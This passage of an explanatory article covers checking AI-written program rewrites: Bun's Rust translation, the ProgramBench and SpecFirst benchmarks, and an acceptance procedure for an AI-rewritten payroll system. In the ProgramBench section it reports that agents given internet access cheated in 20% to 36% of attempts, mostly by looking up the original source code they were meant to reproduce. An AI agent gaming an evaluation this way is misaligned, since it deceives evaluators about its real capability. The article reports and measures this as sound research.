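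Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code switched to the new version of Bun in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The blogger Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code when the newest public release was 1.3.14. A switch that few users noticed is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work, but a single application can't test the rest.

Outside users tested the preview on their own problems. Prisma, which runs customers' programs in the cloud, reports running the same script on both versions, which were supposed to differ in memory use. The old version exceeded a 900 MiB memory limit after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed at or below roughly 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds.

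More bug reports followed the public release. *Bun v1.4.1*, dated 4 September 2026, lists fixes for 202 issues and labels at least 14 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and some libraries could no longer delete a folder and its contents.

The notes don't identify the translation as the cause of these faults, and some may be unrelated to it. Bun's announcement of version 1.4 lists many other changes, including new features and 1,517 additional tests from the test suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun tries to be compatible with. Regressions would have been much easier to trace if the release had contained only the translation.

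The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. Some users will gain more from those fixes than they lose from the regressions, but a company whose program depends on short time limits would not have been among them.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the documentation of an existing program and a copy they can run but not read. The agents must write a program that behaves the same way, but they can choose any language and design. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter.

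The agents therefore have an oracle for any input they try. They have no internet access, which prevents them from looking up the original source code. When Yang and colleagues allowed access, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the attempts by the three stronger models tested, mostly because the agent had looked up that code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain.

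An AI agent also wrote the hidden tests. Unlike the agents under test, it could read the original source code. It ran the original program on varied inputs, recorded the results, and kept adding tests to reach code that earlier tests had not run. The tests check printed output, exit codes (numbers that report success or failure) and any files the program creates. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

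Yang and colleagues looked for tests that accept almost anything by measuring what share of tests a dummy program could pass. A tool that flags weak checks, such as those that look only at the exit code, helped cut that share from 18.5% to 3.7%, and they then deleted every test that the dummy still passed. In a sample of 100 projects, the remaining tests ran 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Coverage varied widely, though, and was only 13% for the documentation tool Doxygen.

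None of the nine models solved a single task completely:

| Model | Tasks with every test passed | Tasks with at least 95% passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% |
| Six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% |

Passing every test is a strict standard. If a program had a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass them all only about 2% of the time. But the lower standard is hard to interpret because one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, as Yang and colleagues warn. A program that passes every test could still fail on untested inputs, and the tests don't measure speed or memory use. They also count the original program's bugs as correct behaviour, which suits a replacement but not a program meant to improve on the original.

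The agents were poor judges of when they had finished. In 98.1% of the runs they chose to submit their program before running out of time or steps, although no program passed all its tests.

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to agents that start coding too soon. One task was to rebuild gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. An agent running GPT-5.5 read the full list of gomplate's function groups early on, never mentioned six of them again, and left them out of its program. This omission alone caused 126 tests to fail.

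Chen and colleagues therefore had a separate agent explore the original program first and write a specification. The agent tried extreme values, deliberate errors and combinations of options. With this specification, four models improved their test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3%. Chen and colleagues report that even the strongest models, such as GPT-5.5, still produced complete solutions less than 1% of the time. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5, the model used for much of the Bun rewrite, so newer models may do better.

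### An acceptance procedure

Suppose a company with 3,000 employees has had AI agents rewrite its old payroll program. The three cases suggest the following order of work.

**1. Preserving the reference.** The team should keep a working copy of the old program, with its settings and data, unchanged during the project. Someone other than the author of the new code, whether a person or a separate agent, should explore the old program and list what it does. The team should then decide what counts as the same result, which for pay should mean equality to the cent. It should also decide at this stage whether the new program should keep any of the old one's known faults, and which ones.

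**2. The tester compares the two on real inputs, then on generated ones.** Two years of records provide 72,000 payslips that employees have already received. The tester should group the differences by cause, because one rounding rule may account for hundreds of them. Real records will contain few unusual cases, so the tester also generates employees who change jobs mid-month or leave on the last day of the month. The tests should run on the same build that the company will use, with as many employees as it has. Tests that ignored build or scale would have missed two of the four Bun regressions that Sumner describes.

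**3. The reviewer adds relations and properties where the old program can't serve as a reference.** The reviewer can't use the old program to check a new feature, or a rule that it always got wrong. These need checks such as "an extra hour of work never lowers an hourly worker's gross pay". Such checks also catch some faults that the translation copied from the original.

**4. Planted faults test the checks.** They should include mistakes that translation tends to cause, such as a different rule for rounding half a cent, a limit that is too low, or a necessary line that never runs. The checks should also be run on a dummy program, and any check it passes is too weak.

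**5. Keeping some tests unseen.** Four of the 24 months are withheld from the agents and run only when the program seems finished. If the agents use the results to fix a fault, the next version is tested on months they haven't seen.

**6. Staged release.** The company first runs both programs every month but pays people according to the old one. It then switches one department to the new program, and later the whole company, keeping the old program ready in case of trouble. If a month with 3,000 payslips shows no errors, the 3/N bound puts the failure rate below about one in 1,000, provided that month is typical and somebody would notice every mistake. A June run doesn't test the rules for December bonuses. The company adds new features only after the switch is complete.

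The order matters because early steps make later ones easier. Releasing in stages can reveal almost any fault, but it relies on users to find them. Bun's developers started this kind of fuzzing on its parsers only after the merge. Doing it earlier, with the old version as the reference, might have spared some users a crash.

### When the program has no predecessor

A completely new program has no old version to compare it with, so somebody first has to decide what it should do, in enough detail to settle disputes. For payroll, a clerk could use the pay agreement to work out a few dozen payslips by hand, chosen to cover the difficult rules. The clerk should finish them before seeing the program's output.

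If staff have been calculating pay in spreadsheets, the company can use two years of those results in place of an old program's output, though they will contain human errors. Even where no past results exist, there are usually past inputs, such as timesheets and contracts.

For the second step, a different model can write another version from the pay agreement, mainly to show where the agreement is unclear. A match between the two AI-written versions is weaker evidence that the program is correct than a match with an old program that has paid people correctly for years.

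Testers then have to rely much more on relations and properties. It helps to divide the program up. A payroll program also reads files, handles dates and produces bank payments, and these parts can be compared with established libraries or published standards. That leaves the company's own pay rules. If the agents keep those in a separate part of perhaps a few hundred lines, a person can read them all, which was not feasible for Bun.

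The release also has to be slower, because there is no old program to return to. The company can release the program first to a group of employees whose pay is simple and easy to correct, and continue to calculate pay by hand for a sample of employees every month. It has to keep checking after everyone has moved to the new program, since some pay rules apply only once a year.
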